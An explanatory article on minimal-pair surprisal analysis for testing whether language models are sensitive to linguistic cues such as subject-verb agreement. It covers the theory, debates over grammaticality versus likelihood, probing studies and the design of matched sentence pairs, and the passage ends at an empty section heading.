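# Minimal-Pair Surprisal Analysis: Testing Whether Language Models Use Specific Linguistic Cues

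## Surprisal, minimal pairs and cues

Minimal-pair surprisal analysis tests whether a language model, a program that predicts text word by word, is sensitive to a particular property of language. A researcher writes two sentences that differ only in that property, runs the model on both, and compares the probabilities it gives them. If the correct sentence reliably gets the higher probability, that is evidence that the property affects the model's predictions. The method grew out of psychological research on reading. Researchers have since applied it to English grammar, other languages and systems that translate sign language.

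### From next-word probabilities to surprisal

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. During training, an algorithm goes through a very large body of text and, at each position, adjusts the model to give a slightly higher probability to the word that actually came next. Many models split words into smaller pieces and predict one piece at a time, so a word's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces.

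The same multiplication gives the probability of a whole sentence. Each word contributes its probability given everything before it:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model reading "The woman laughs" gives "The" a probability of 1/8 at the start, "woman" 1/128 after "The", and "laughs" 1/512 after "The woman". Leaving out the full stop, the sentence then has a probability of 1/8 × 1/128 × 1/512 = 1/524,288. Products like this shrink quickly as sentences get longer, so researchers work with logarithms.

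The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

S(wᵢ) = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. A word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, because 8 is 2 to the power of 3. A word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit, with no upper limit. Some papers use natural logarithms and give surprisal in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words, which is 3 + 7 + 9 = 19 bits in the invented example.

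### Minimal pairs and how to score them

We can learn almost nothing about grammar from the figure of 19 bits alone. Language models give every string of words, even an ungrammatical one, a probability above zero, and a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to its form. For example, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) report in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, assigns higher surprisal to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People rarely write about several moons, and this raises the surprisal more than the verb error does.

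A minimal pair removes such influences because its two sentences, one right and one wrong, differ only in the property under test. *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* (Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The woman laughs" and "The woman laugh", which differ only in subject-verb agreement. The verb is the critical region, where the model's surprisal should differ between the two sentences.

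The surprisal difference is the surprisal of the wrong sentence minus the surprisal of the right one:

surprisal difference = S(wrong) − S(right)

The predicted result is a positive value. Continuing with invented numbers, suppose the model gives "laugh" a probability of 1/8,192 after "The woman", which is 13 bits. The wrong sentence then has a surprisal of 3 + 7 + 13 = 23 bits. The difference is 4 bits, so the model gives the right sentence 16 times the probability of the wrong one. The first two words cancel out because they are the same in both sentences. The sentence score here is the sum of the word surprisals, but other scores can be used, such as the average per word.

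One pair is weak evidence, so researchers test dozens or thousands. Minimal-pair accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive surprisal difference. Chance is 50%, because a model with no basis for favouring either sentence would be right on about half the pairs. A score far below 50% means that something consistently pushes the model towards the wrong sentence.

Accuracy depends only on the direction of each difference, not its size. If one model has differences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 bits on four pairs and another has 8, 6, 9 and −1, the first scores 100% and the second 75%. But a difference of 0.1 bits makes the right sentence only about 7% more probable than the wrong one, so the first model barely distinguishes them.

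Real models differ just as much in the size of the effect. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, tested four neural networks on sentences like "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet". This is grammatical, but "brought" looks like the main verb until "tripped" forces a different reading. Psycholinguists call such a sentence a garden path. Inserting "who was" before "brought" prevents the misreading, and it lowered the surprisal at "tripped" in all four networks. The reduction was 3.6 bits in one network and 0.3 bits in the smallest network, which means the two words made "tripped" about twelve times as likely in the first and about 1.2 times as likely in the second.

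Accuracy also gives every pair equal weight, however unusual its words. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) measures separately whether models get agreement right across a wide range of verbs and whether they get it right on the verbs they are likely to produce. Language models of that time still had trouble with agreement on unlikely verbs, but they did well when the test weighted each verb by the probability the model gave it. Which measure to use depends on whether the question is about general mastery of a rule or about ordinary output.

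### Three claims about a cue

A linguistic cue is a feature of the input that gives information about structure or meaning. The "-s" in "laughs" is a cue that its subject is singular. The word "that" can mark the start of a relative clause, and in American Sign Language, raised eyebrows can turn a statement into a yes-or-no question.

The claim that a model "uses" a cue has three possible meanings. The weakest is that the training data contain the cue, which is a fact about the data that a search can settle. A stronger one is that the model's probabilities respond to the cue, so that changing only the cue in a sentence shifts the surprisals. The strongest is that the model depends on the cue, so that its sensitivity to the phenomenon disappears, or nearly does, when the cue is missing.

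A model may show no visible response to a cue that was present in its training data, as with the raised eyebrows that mark questions in American Sign Language. Karabüklü and colleagues studied a system that translates video of the language into English and was trained on videos showing the signers' faces. For each video of a question, they compared the surprisal of the correct English question ("Are Jen and Joe married?") with that of the matching statement ("Jen and Joe are married"). In 93 videos, raised eyebrows were the main sign of a question and nothing on the hands marked it. The system's accuracy on these, meaning how often the correct sentence had the lower surprisal, was 9%, and it was still 9% when the eyes and eyebrows were greyed out. Accuracy on videos of statements was 97%, so the system evidently favours English statements whatever the signer's face is doing. It may still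 respond weakly to the eyebrows, because accuracy changes only when a response is large enough to change which sentence has the lower surprisal.

A model can respond to a cue without depending on it when the language marks the same thing twice. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, tested a recurrent neural network, a type that processes text one word at a time, on sentences like "The farmer that the parents love swims". The verb "love" must agree with "parents", not "farmer". The network gave the correct sentence the higher probability in 84% of pairs, and in 71% when "that" was removed ("The farmer the parents love swims"). Its probabilities therefore respond to "that", but its accuracy on agreement stays well above chance without it. This is probably because the verb still directly follows its subject, which is a second cue. People who judged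 the same kinds of sentences did about equally well with "that" (78%) and without it (79%).

The sign language system comes much closer to depending on a single cue, the hands, when it processes numbers. Signers form numbers with their hands and sometimes mouth the word as well. On 119 pairs that differed in a number, accuracy was 87% with the full video and 78% with the mouth greyed out, or about eleven fewer correct pairs. With the hands greyed out, accuracy was 61%, not far above chance.

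A difference in surprisal between two sentences, however large, is evidence that the model responds to the cue. Testing whether the model depends on the cue requires removing it and measuring what happens.

### Where the method comes from

Surprisal entered the study of sentence processing as a measure of how hard a word is for a human reader. In *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (2001), John Hale proposed that reading time at a word should rise with its surprisal, which he computed from a grammar whose rules carried probabilities. His best-known example is the garden-path sentence "the horse raced past the barn fell". Under a small hand-built grammar, "fell" had a surprisal of 5.9 bits, while no earlier word had more than 1 bit. Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, derived the same measure differently. He described a reader as holding a set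 of possible sentence structures, each with a probability, and measured difficulty by how far a new word changes those probabilities. The new word rules out some structures and scales up the rest by a common factor, 1 divided by the word's probability. The logarithm of that factor is the word's surprisal.

Levy concluded that two models that give the same word probabilities predict the same reading difficulty, whatever goes on inside them. This made it easy for later researchers to replace grammars with neural networks. There is strong evidence that reading time rises linearly with surprisal. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) analysed over 2.2 million measurements from six datasets and found this relationship in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*. An earlier experiment had found that reading time changes linearly with probability instead,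 but a 2026 replication with eye-tracking failed to reproduce that result, according to *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

Other parts of the theory face objections. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) points out that surprisal underpredicts how much garden paths slow people down. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) object to treating different networks' surprisals as interchangeable, since the networks arrive at them in different ways. In *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, Cotterell (2026) argues that one can construct a language model whose surprisal fits any pattern of reading difficulty, so the theory predicts nothing until someone limits the choice of model on independent grounds. Minimal-pair analysis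 does not need the theory to be true of people, because it uses surprisal to describe the model, and surprisal is by definition computed from the model's probabilities.

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) moved from testing readers to testing networks in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a built-in memory, were then the standard architecture for language models. They collected Wikipedia sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", and checked whether the model gave "are" a higher probability than "is". The language model erred in 6.78% of cases, while a network trained specifically to guess singular or plural erred in 0.83%. Most cases were easy, though, since the nouns before the verb were enough to settle about 95% of them. The language model did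 worse than chance when several nouns of the wrong number stood between the subject and the verb. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict the next word is not enough to learn agreement. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) ran the same test in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* and found that LSTMs do learn agreement if they are large enough.

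Marvin and Linzen used templates to construct about 350,000 sentence pairs instead of using collected sentences. The benchmark BLiMP later extended this approach to many more phenomena. They compared whole sentences rather than single verbs because some errors have no single location. For example, "Most students have ever lived here" is wrong only because "most" and "ever" occur together. They also explained that no fixed probability threshold could separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, because there are infinitely many grammatical sentences and some must fall below any threshold. Their recurrent network scored 94% on simple agreement but 50% when a relative clause like "that the parents love" separated the subject and verb. People scored 85% on those sentences.

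Futrell and colleagues then applied the methods of reading experiments to neural networks. They wrote sets of matched sentences, treated surprisal at each word as the counterpart of reading time, and analysed the results with the statistics psychologists use. One set tested whether networks use a verb's grammar to find the end of a clause. "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle" misleads readers because "the vet" looks like the object of "scratched". Replacing "scratched" with "struggled", which cannot take an object, should reduce the confusion. It did in two LSTMs trained on about 90 million and 800 million words. A small LSTM trained on about one million words showed no reliable difference between the two kinds of verb, although a million words of English contain plenty of both.

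## What a surprisal difference can and cannot show

When a model consistently assigns higher surprisal to the wrong sentence in a pair, researchers usually conclude that it has learned something about the property that separates the two sentences. Most disputes about the method concern one of the steps in the argument for this conclusion.

### The argument step by step

1. The two sentences in each pair differ only in the property under test.
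2. When both sentences have the same meaning, a model that has learned the property gives the wrong one less probability.
3. Across many pairs with different words, the surprisal difference is consistently positive.
4. Therefore the model is sensitive to the property.

Inferring from a surprisal difference that a model uses a cue would be a fallacy without the requirement that the sentences differ in only one property. Similarly, showing the right time doesn't prove that a clock works, because a stopped clock is sometimes right. *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024) uses this comparison against researchers who infer human-like grammar from a good score on one task. A model computes its probabilities from the words alone, so if two sentences get different probabilities and differ only in the tested property, that property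 must be responsible. Repeating the test with other words rules out the possibility that the result comes from a peculiarity of one verb or noun.

We still need the premise about what a trained model should do to know which sign to expect and to interpret failures. If a model that has learned agreement must produce positive differences, then differences around zero are evidence that the model has not learned it.

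In practice no pair meets the requirement exactly, because changing a property means changing a word, and "laugh" and "laughs" each have their own frequency. Careful construction keeps such side effects small. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, give an example of sentences that aren't matched. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times as probable because the grammatical one has rarer words. Futrell and Mahowald add that word frequency, length and plausibility also affect how fast people read and which sentences they judge grammatical, which is why psychologists match their sentences too.

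A surprisal difference can show that the property being tested affects the model's probabilities, but not which cue produces the effect. In "The woman laughs", several cues favour the right verb. The subject is singular, the nearest noun is singular, and "woman laughs" is more common than "woman laugh". A program that only counted two-word sequences would probably pass this test. Futrell and Mahowald cite a finding that a simple model of this kind does fairly well on some parts of BLiMP, though worse than a neural network.

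"The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is a harder test. Agreement with the nearest noun, "cabinet", would give "is", and counting sequences of up to four words does not help, because "keys" and "are" are the first and last of five words. A positive difference here therefore means that the model has other information, which could be the subject or the first noun in the sentence, since here they are the same word. A sentence like "The farmer that the parents love swims" separates the two, because "love" agrees with the second noun. Each new kind of pair rules out one rival explanation, but others always remain, so pairs alone cannot show that the model depends on one particular cue.

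### Why the probability of the message cancels

Researchers assumed for years, with little justification beyond intuition, that a model that has learned a rule should give the wrong sentence less probability than the right one. This is not obvious, and Hu, Wilcox, Song, Mahowald and Levy gave a theory of it in the paper that the moons example comes from.

The theory describes how text comes about. A writer has a message to express, and some messages are far more common than others. The writer then either produces the sentence that the grammar assigns to that message or makes an error. The probability of a sentence s is the sum over all the ways in which it could have arisen:

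P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here m is a message, and g is 1 if the writer followed the grammar and 0 if the writer made an error. The sum runs over all messages and both values of g.

Hu and colleagues simplify the formula by assuming that each message has exactly one correct sentence and each correct sentence expresses exactly one message. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" mean the same thing, so the theory counts the choice of wording as part of the message. An ungrammatical sentence is not the correct form of any message and can arise only through an error. They also assume that an error occurs with a small probability ε (epsilon) and can take any of K forms.

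Now take a minimal pair whose right sentence expresses message m. There are two ways to get the right sentence. A writer can mean m and express it correctly, which has probability (1 − ε) × P(m), or can mean something else and produce this sentence by accident. The accidents contribute very little unless some similar sentence expresses a vastly more probable message. Since 1 − ε is close to 1, that gives

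P(right) ≈ P(m)

The wrong sentence needs an error. Two errors in a row are much rarer than one, so we can ignore everything except the messages whose correct sentence is a single error away. Call these the neighbours:

P(wrong) ≈ (ε / K) × P(neighbours)

Usually m is itself the most important neighbour. Let A stand for P(neighbours) / (K × P(m)), that is, the probability of the neighbours compared with that of m, divided by the number of possible errors. Then P(wrong) ≈ ε × A × P(m), and the surprisal difference is

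S(wrong) − S(right) ≈ −log₂(ε × A × P(m)) + log₂ P(m) = log₂(1/ε) − log₂ A

The message probability P(m) appears in both surprisals and drops out. What remains is the cost of the error, adjusted by A.

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and the other constants equal to 1, the difference is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. This difference is the same for ordinary and bizarre messages. If the right sentence has a surprisal of 20 bits, the wrong one has about 30, and if the right one has 70, the wrong one has about 80. If there are instead 32 possible errors and m is still the only neighbour, A is 1/32 and the difference grows by 5 bits to about 15.

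The derivation treats ε as roughly the same for every message and A as roughly the same for every pair. Neither assumption is exactly true. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that messages with several nested clauses probably lead to more errors. Some errors are also much more common than others. In "The key to the cabinets are on the table", the plural "cabinets" can lead people to write "are" instead of "is", and *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of mistake as common. Under the theory, a model that predicted real text perfectly would show a small surprisal difference for such a pair. The size of a difference therefore depends partly on how often people make the error, and a small difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a weak grasp of the rule.

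### Moons and Cordelia

Under the theory, the wrong sentence gets the higher probability whenever A is larger than 1/ε. With the numbers above, this happens when the neighbours together are more than 1,000 times as probable as the message of the right sentence.

This explains GPT-2's result with the moons, where the wrong sentence had the lower surprisal. "The moon emerge" is one error away from both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges", and the message of the second is far more common. Suppose people write about one moon 4,000 times as often as about several, with ε at 1/1,000 and K at 1. Then "The moon emerge" is 1/1,000 × 4,001, or about four times, as probable as "The moons emerge". The surprisal difference is −2 bits, even though the model in this example treats errors as rare. The difference between "The moon emerge" and "The moon emerges" is the expected 10 bits.

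The next case adds a rare name. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not. But the ungrammatical sentence differs by only one word from both "He went to the store himself" and "She went to the store herself", and sentences that start with a pronoun are far more common than sentences about anyone called Cordelia. A model that gives the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability may still have learned how reflexive pronouns work. A fair test would keep Cordelia in both sentences and change only "herself" to "himself".

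In both cases, the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether a pair is good. Hu and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about this. Their definition requires that the wrong sentence is probably a failed attempt to express the right sentence's message, which should exclude the pair "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge". Yet their count of seven minimal pairs in the moon example includes this one, because they count every right and wrong sentence that are one change apart. Of the two criteria, only the one about the message makes P(m) cancel.

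The theory can be tested, although a sceptic could object that its defenders can blame any failure on a difference in message. For any failed pair, we can use the theory to find a better-matched one. If a model gave "The moon emerge" more probability than "The moon emerges", a difference in message could not explain it. The theory also makes predictions about large collections of sentences, which can turn out to be false.

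### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues tested three predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English, and a Chinese GPT-2 and a Chinese version of Llama-3-8B for Chinese.

If a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar, the probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair should rise and fall together, because a pair with an unusual message should have two improbable sentences. If only grammar mattered, every ungrammatical sentence would have about the same tiny probability. The researchers found a strong correlation between the two sentences' log-probabilities in every dataset. They also expected the correlation to weaken as the two sentences' meanings grew further apart. To test this, they used a separate model that places sentences with similar meanings close together, and sorted the pairs into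 ten groups by distance. The correlation generally fell from the closest group to the most distant.

This correlation is fairly weak support for the theory. The two sentences of a pair share nearly all their words, so a model that used only word frequencies would produce a similar correlation.

**Surprisal differences should match human judgements.** In the theory, the probability of the message also cancels when people rate the two sentences, so the gap between the ratings should depend on how bad the error is. The English test used 1,883 pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the Chinese test used 213 pairs from a syntax textbook. Native speakers rated each sentence individually on a seven-point scale. The researchers first discarded the most loosely matched pairs, such as one that paired a sentence about falling apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence".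 In both languages, pairs with a larger gap in the ratings tended to have a larger surprisal difference.

This is a better test because human ratings do not come from the model. In English, the correlation also weakened as the meanings diverged, as predicted, but in Chinese it showed no clear decline. Hu and colleagues suggest that the English pairs covered a wider range of distances, that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect somewhat different factors, or that the Chinese model of sentence meaning was worse. The small sample may be enough to explain the difference, since 213 pairs in ten groups leave about 20 in each.

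Probability should do badly at sorting unpaired sentences, because the effect of each sentence's message no longer cancels out. The researchers pooled all the sentences of a dataset and calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is how often a randomly chosen right sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the score is useless, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. The AUC was never above 0.75, whether the researchers used the plain log-probability or one of four adjusted versions. The same models gave the right sentence the higher score in roughly 80% of pairs.

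A model can pick the right sentence in every pair and still be poor at separating right sentences from wrong ones across pairs. Suppose every error adds exactly 10 bits of surprisal. One pair has surprisals of 30 and 40 bits, right sentence first, and another has 80 and 90. Pair accuracy is 100%. But there are four ways to combine a right sentence with a wrong one, and in one of them the right sentence (80 bits) is more surprising than the wrong one (40 bits), so the AUC is 0.75. With ten pairs spaced 50 bits apart, pair accuracy is still 100% but the AUC falls to 0.55, because the 10 bits added by an error are small compared with the differences between messages.

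### People judge one sentence at a time

Leivada, Dentella and Günther regard this same result as a serious problem for the method. They point out that a person can judge whether a single sentence is grammatical without seeing a second version, and that a sentence either breaks a rule or does not. They argue that if probabilities carried information about grammar, there should be a surprisal threshold with ungrammatical sentences above it and grammatical ones below.

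They searched for such a threshold in probabilities that other researchers had collected from 13 models on two datasets, including BLiMP. Even the best possible threshold for each model classified only 55% to 61% of sentences correctly. They call it a double standard to test people on single sentences and models on pairs, and write that a need for comparisons "already counts as an inherent discrepancy from humans".

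Hu and colleagues reply that their theory predicts the lack of a probability threshold separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. In the theory, a sentence is either grammatical or not, but its probability also depends on the probability of its message, so even a model that had learned every rule of English would have no such threshold. They also argue that a fair test has to suit the system being tested.

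The reply justifies using pairs, but it does not show that models can judge a single sentence as people do. Leivada and colleagues are right that high accuracy on pairs is poor evidence for "human-like" grammatical ability. The lack of a threshold does not affect the weaker claim that a model is sensitive to a property.

The same paper also suggests that differences may be positive because grammatical sentences are more common in the training data. This cannot be true of whole sentences that researchers wrote for a test, because the model has most likely never seen either version. It may well be true of short sequences like "woman laughs". In that case the objection is about which cue the model uses, and researchers can answer it with better test sentences.

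In 2025 a larger group returned to the argument with an experiment. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, started from 50 ordinary sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending in four ways:

| Kind of change | Example ending |
|---|---|
| Grammatical but less frequent | a glass of cold beer |
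| Ungrammatical | a glass of water cold |
| Odd given what people usually do | a glass of cold tears |
| Odd in meaning | a glass of cold laptops |

The researchers ran eight models, with about 1 to 32 billion parameters, on these sentences. "Cold laptops" raised surprisal more than "water cold" in all eight models, by between 2.3 and 4.7 bits on average, though "water cold" should have raised it the most if probability tracked grammar in particular. "Cold tears" was about as surprising as "water cold" in seven models and more surprising in the eighth. The researchers compare inferring bad grammar from high surprisal to inferring too much salt from a diner's look of disgust, when the cause could be too much oregano.

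The comparison is apt for anyone who looks at a surprisal value without knowing how the sentences differ. But changing "water" to "laptops" changes the message to an implausible one, so the theory of message and error predicts a large difference here, for the same reason that it predicts trouble with the moons. The experiment therefore supports both sides' view that a large surprisal difference alone doesn't show a grammatical cause, so we can identify the cause only from the design of the pair.

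Leivada and colleagues go further, saying that minimal pairs restrict the possible violations artificially, so that higher surprisal will inevitably tend to coincide with ungrammaticality. This claim is too strong. A controlled experiment is meant to restrict the differences to one, and a model may still not respond to that difference. The recurrent network that Marvin and Linzen tested scored at chance (50%) when a relative clause separated subject and verb. In the 2025 experiment, every model did respond to the reversed word order, with surprisal more than 7.8 bits higher for the ungrammatical endings than for the less frequent grammatical ones.

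### Likely and grammatical

Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, makes a more fundamental objection. He argues that people can recognize an unlikely sentence as correct or a likely one as incorrect. Language models only assign likelihoods, so he considers this distinction "entirely foreign" to them. To illustrate, he gave GPT-4 the beginning "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. GPT-4 chose "are", which is ungrammatical because the verb must agree with "duck", over "destroys", which is strange but grammatical.

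As evidence about agreement, the example has the same flaw as the pair with Cordelia, because "are" is one of the most common words in English and "destroys" is an unlikely verb for a little duck. A matched test would compare "destroys" with "destroy". Katzir also asked a chatbot a question instead of measuring its probabilities, and the answer depends on other abilities besides grammar. But he says that his chatbot conversations are only illustrations and that his argument does not depend on any single answer. Hu and colleagues note that in a later paper Katzir and the linguist Danny Fox accept that probability can sometimes align with grammaticality well enough to be informative.

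Katzir claims that language models have no notion of grammaticality separate from likelihood. Surprisal differences cannot settle this, because they are computed from the model's probabilities, in which grammaticality and likelihood are already mixed. The theory of Hu and colleagues shows only that a separate grammatical component could contribute to those probabilities. Whether real models have such a component is a question about their internal workings, and two studies from 2026 investigate it directly.

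### Evidence from inside the models

Each layer of a language model represents every word, or piece of a word, in a sentence as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train a simple program, called a linear probe, to predict some fact about the sentence from its hidden states. The probe only multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its success suggests that the information was already present in the hidden states in an accessible form.

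Wang and colleagues trained such a probe to detect grammaticality. They took 50,000 English sentences from newspaper text and books and damaged copies of them by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling a short stretch. A language model labeled about 94% of the damaged sentences in a sample ungrammatical. The probe learned to separate the originals from the damaged copies using the hidden states of six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They then tested it on standard collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where the errors are much subtler than those in its training data.

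On the English grammar collections, the probe distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' probabilities did. On pairs of grammatical sentences in which one described an implausible event, the probabilities did better. We would expect this if the probe measured something closer to grammar than to likelihood. The probe's scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with sentence probability (0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and dataset).

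The probe also worked in languages it had not been trained on. With Gemma-2-9B, it raised the AUC for Swedish sentences from 0.66 to 0.83 and for Russian ones from 0.47 to 0.65. But on matched Dutch pairs, probability was more accurate than the probe in all four models tested, by 86% to 84% in Gemma-2-9B. Comparing probabilities within a pair removes much of the noise that the probe was supposed to overcome, so it makes sense that the probe helps less there.

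Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, then subtracted one average from the other. The probe classifies a new sentence by which way its hidden state points along the resulting direction. They counted a probe as successful only if it beat probes built from randomly shuffled labels by at least five percentage points.

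They first built the probe from example sentences in linguistics papers and a syntax textbook and tested it on the 67 sentence types of BLiMP. It succeeded on 13% of the types in the smallest model and 94% in the largest. Probes built from one grammatical phenomenon often worked on others, but were more accurate on the one they were built from. The probes worked at the critical region, where the sentence first becomes ungrammatical, and failed at the word just before it. This rules out the possibility that they were detecting a difference present from the start of the sentences.

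Li and Kim then tested whether their probes were measuring probability. They built probes from misleading examples, taking the ungrammatical sentences from the most probable 20% and the grammatical ones from the least probable 20%. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to treat improbable sentences as grammatical, and so would have failed on new sentences. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model, and in some it rose.

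Accuracy fell by only about one point on average when Li and Kim built probes from plausible sentences and applied them to implausible ones like "the cold laptops". Grammar probes also picked up some information about plausibility and truth, but they transferred to tests of those properties only 11% of the time, compared with 56% for other grammatical tests. When Li and Kim removed from the grammar direction whatever it shared with the directions for these other properties, the probes worked almost as well as before.

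The researchers applied English probes to German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese in five of the stronger models. Success rates barely changed in the Llama models, whose training deliberately included many languages, and fell sharply in two of the others.

After these two studies, it is hard to maintain that language models cannot distinguish at all between likely and grammatical sentences. Li and Kim say they have settled whether models can represent grammaticality at all, and the evidence for the larger models is good. But in the five models they chose for the language experiment, their probes averaged only about 67% accuracy on English, where guessing would give 50%. They also do not know how models come to represent a sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical, and their probes found no trace of some kinds of error.

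The studies also leave open whether the models use this information. A probe can find something in the hidden states that the model does not use to predict the next word. Surprisal has the opposite limitation, since it reflects what affects the predictions but not how the model arrives at them. When Li and Kim used their probes to choose between the two sentences of a pair, probability did better in small models, by up to 13 points, while the probes did better in some large ones, by up to 7. The probes did better on some types of sentence in nearly every model, and probability did better on others. Li and Kim conclude that grammatical information in the hidden states does not always reach the output. A surprisal difference near zero is therefore weaker evidence than a clearly positive one, because the model may still represent a property that its predictions do not reflect.

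## Building matched sentences

Much of the labour in a minimal-pair study goes into writing the sentences.

### One item, step by step

Suppose we want to know whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject when a noun of the other number stands between them. The grammatical sentence is "The key to the cabinets is on the table", where "cabinets" is the distracting noun. A bad partner for it would be "The latchkeys to all of the armoires in the kitchen is asleep in bed". This sentence contains an agreement error, and any model will assign it higher surprisal, but it has several other faults that would also raise its surprisal.

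One sentence in the pair is too long, and every extra word raises a sentence's surprisal. Shortening that sentence to "The latchkeys to the armoires is asleep in bed" gives both sentences nine words.

"Latchkeys" and "armoires" are rare, and rare words have high surprisal almost anywhere. Using the words of the correct sentence instead gives "The keys to the cabinets is asleep in bed".

Keys do not sleep, so a sentence saying that they do is implausible. The effect of that implausibility cancels only if both sentences in the pair share it. This leads to the sentence "The keys to the cabinets is on the table", which has a plausible message.

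Now the sentences differ by a single letter, but they differ at the second word, four words before the error, so the surprisals of "key" and "keys" and of every word after them enter the comparison. The distracting noun also no longer works as a distractor, since both nouns are plural. Changing the verb instead, to give "The key to the cabinets are on the table", solves both problems. The first five words are then identical, so their surprisals cancel exactly, and the critical region is the sixth word in both sentences.

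The words after the verb also matter if we score the whole sentence. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "The cats are numerous". A model could favour it over "The cats is numerous" just because "are numerous" is a much more common sequence than "is numerous", even if it expected "is" after "The cats". "On the table" avoids this problem because it follows either verb equally well.

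One fault remains, and no change to this pair can cure it. If every subject in the test is singular, "is" is always the right answer, and a model that always favours "is" will score 100%. The cure is counterbalancing, which means making each answer right equally often. We add a mirror image of the first pair:

| Subject | Right sentence | Wrong sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | The key to the cabinets is on the table | The key to the cabinets are on the table |
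| Plural | The keys to the cabinet are on the table | The keys to the cabinet is on the table |

These four sentences make up one item. *CausalGym* (2024) describes how SyntaxGym, a collection of grammar tests for language models, uses this layout for agreement. SyntaxGym also divides every sentence of an item into the same sequence of regions, so that a program can compare surprisal at the same point in each.

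A little algebra shows what counterbalancing does. Let a be the number of bits that agreement contributes to the surprisal difference, and b the model's general preference for "is", and assume that b is the same in both pairs. Then

singular pair: a + b
plural pair: a − b
average: a

A model that ignores the subject (a = 0) but prefers "is" by 2 bits has differences of 2 and −2, so its accuracy is 50% and its average difference is zero. If agreement contributes 1 bit, the differences are 3 and −1. Accuracy is still 50%, but the average difference of 1 bit shows that the model is sensitive to agreement. The average difference is therefore worth reporting alongside accuracy.

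Real models have such preferences. BLiMP includes pairs in which "that" is right and a question word is wrong ("Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad", not "who many organizations"), and others in which the reverse holds ("Nina has learned who most men sound like", not "that most men sound like"). An LSTM scored 97% when "that" was right and 43% when it was wrong, while people scored 97% and 77%. Someone who tested only the pairs in which "that" is right would have concluded that the LSTM had mastered the construction. The sign language translation system that favoured English statements had a similar preference.

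Counterbalancing the verb still leaves some shortcuts. In our item, the noun nearest the verb always has the wrong number, so a model could pass by choosing the verb that disagrees with that noun. Adding pairs in which both nouns have the same number ("The key to the cabinet is on the table") rules this out. The subject is also always the first noun. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, point out that this is true of all six subject-verb agreement sets in BLiMP, so the rule "agree with the first noun" solves them all. That rule fails on a sentence like "Under the papers the key to the cabinets is hard to see", where the subject is singular but the first and last nouns are plural.

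Some benchmarks contain much cruder giveaways. In Zorro, a test set for models trained on speech to children, always picking the sentence whose third-last word is "the" gives a perfect score on one set of pairs. Another set can be solved by picking the sentence that contains "more" or "fewer". Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote simple rules like these for every set, without referring to sentence structure. The rules scored 94% on Zorro and 84% on BLiMP.

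### Templates, handwritten pairs and edited text

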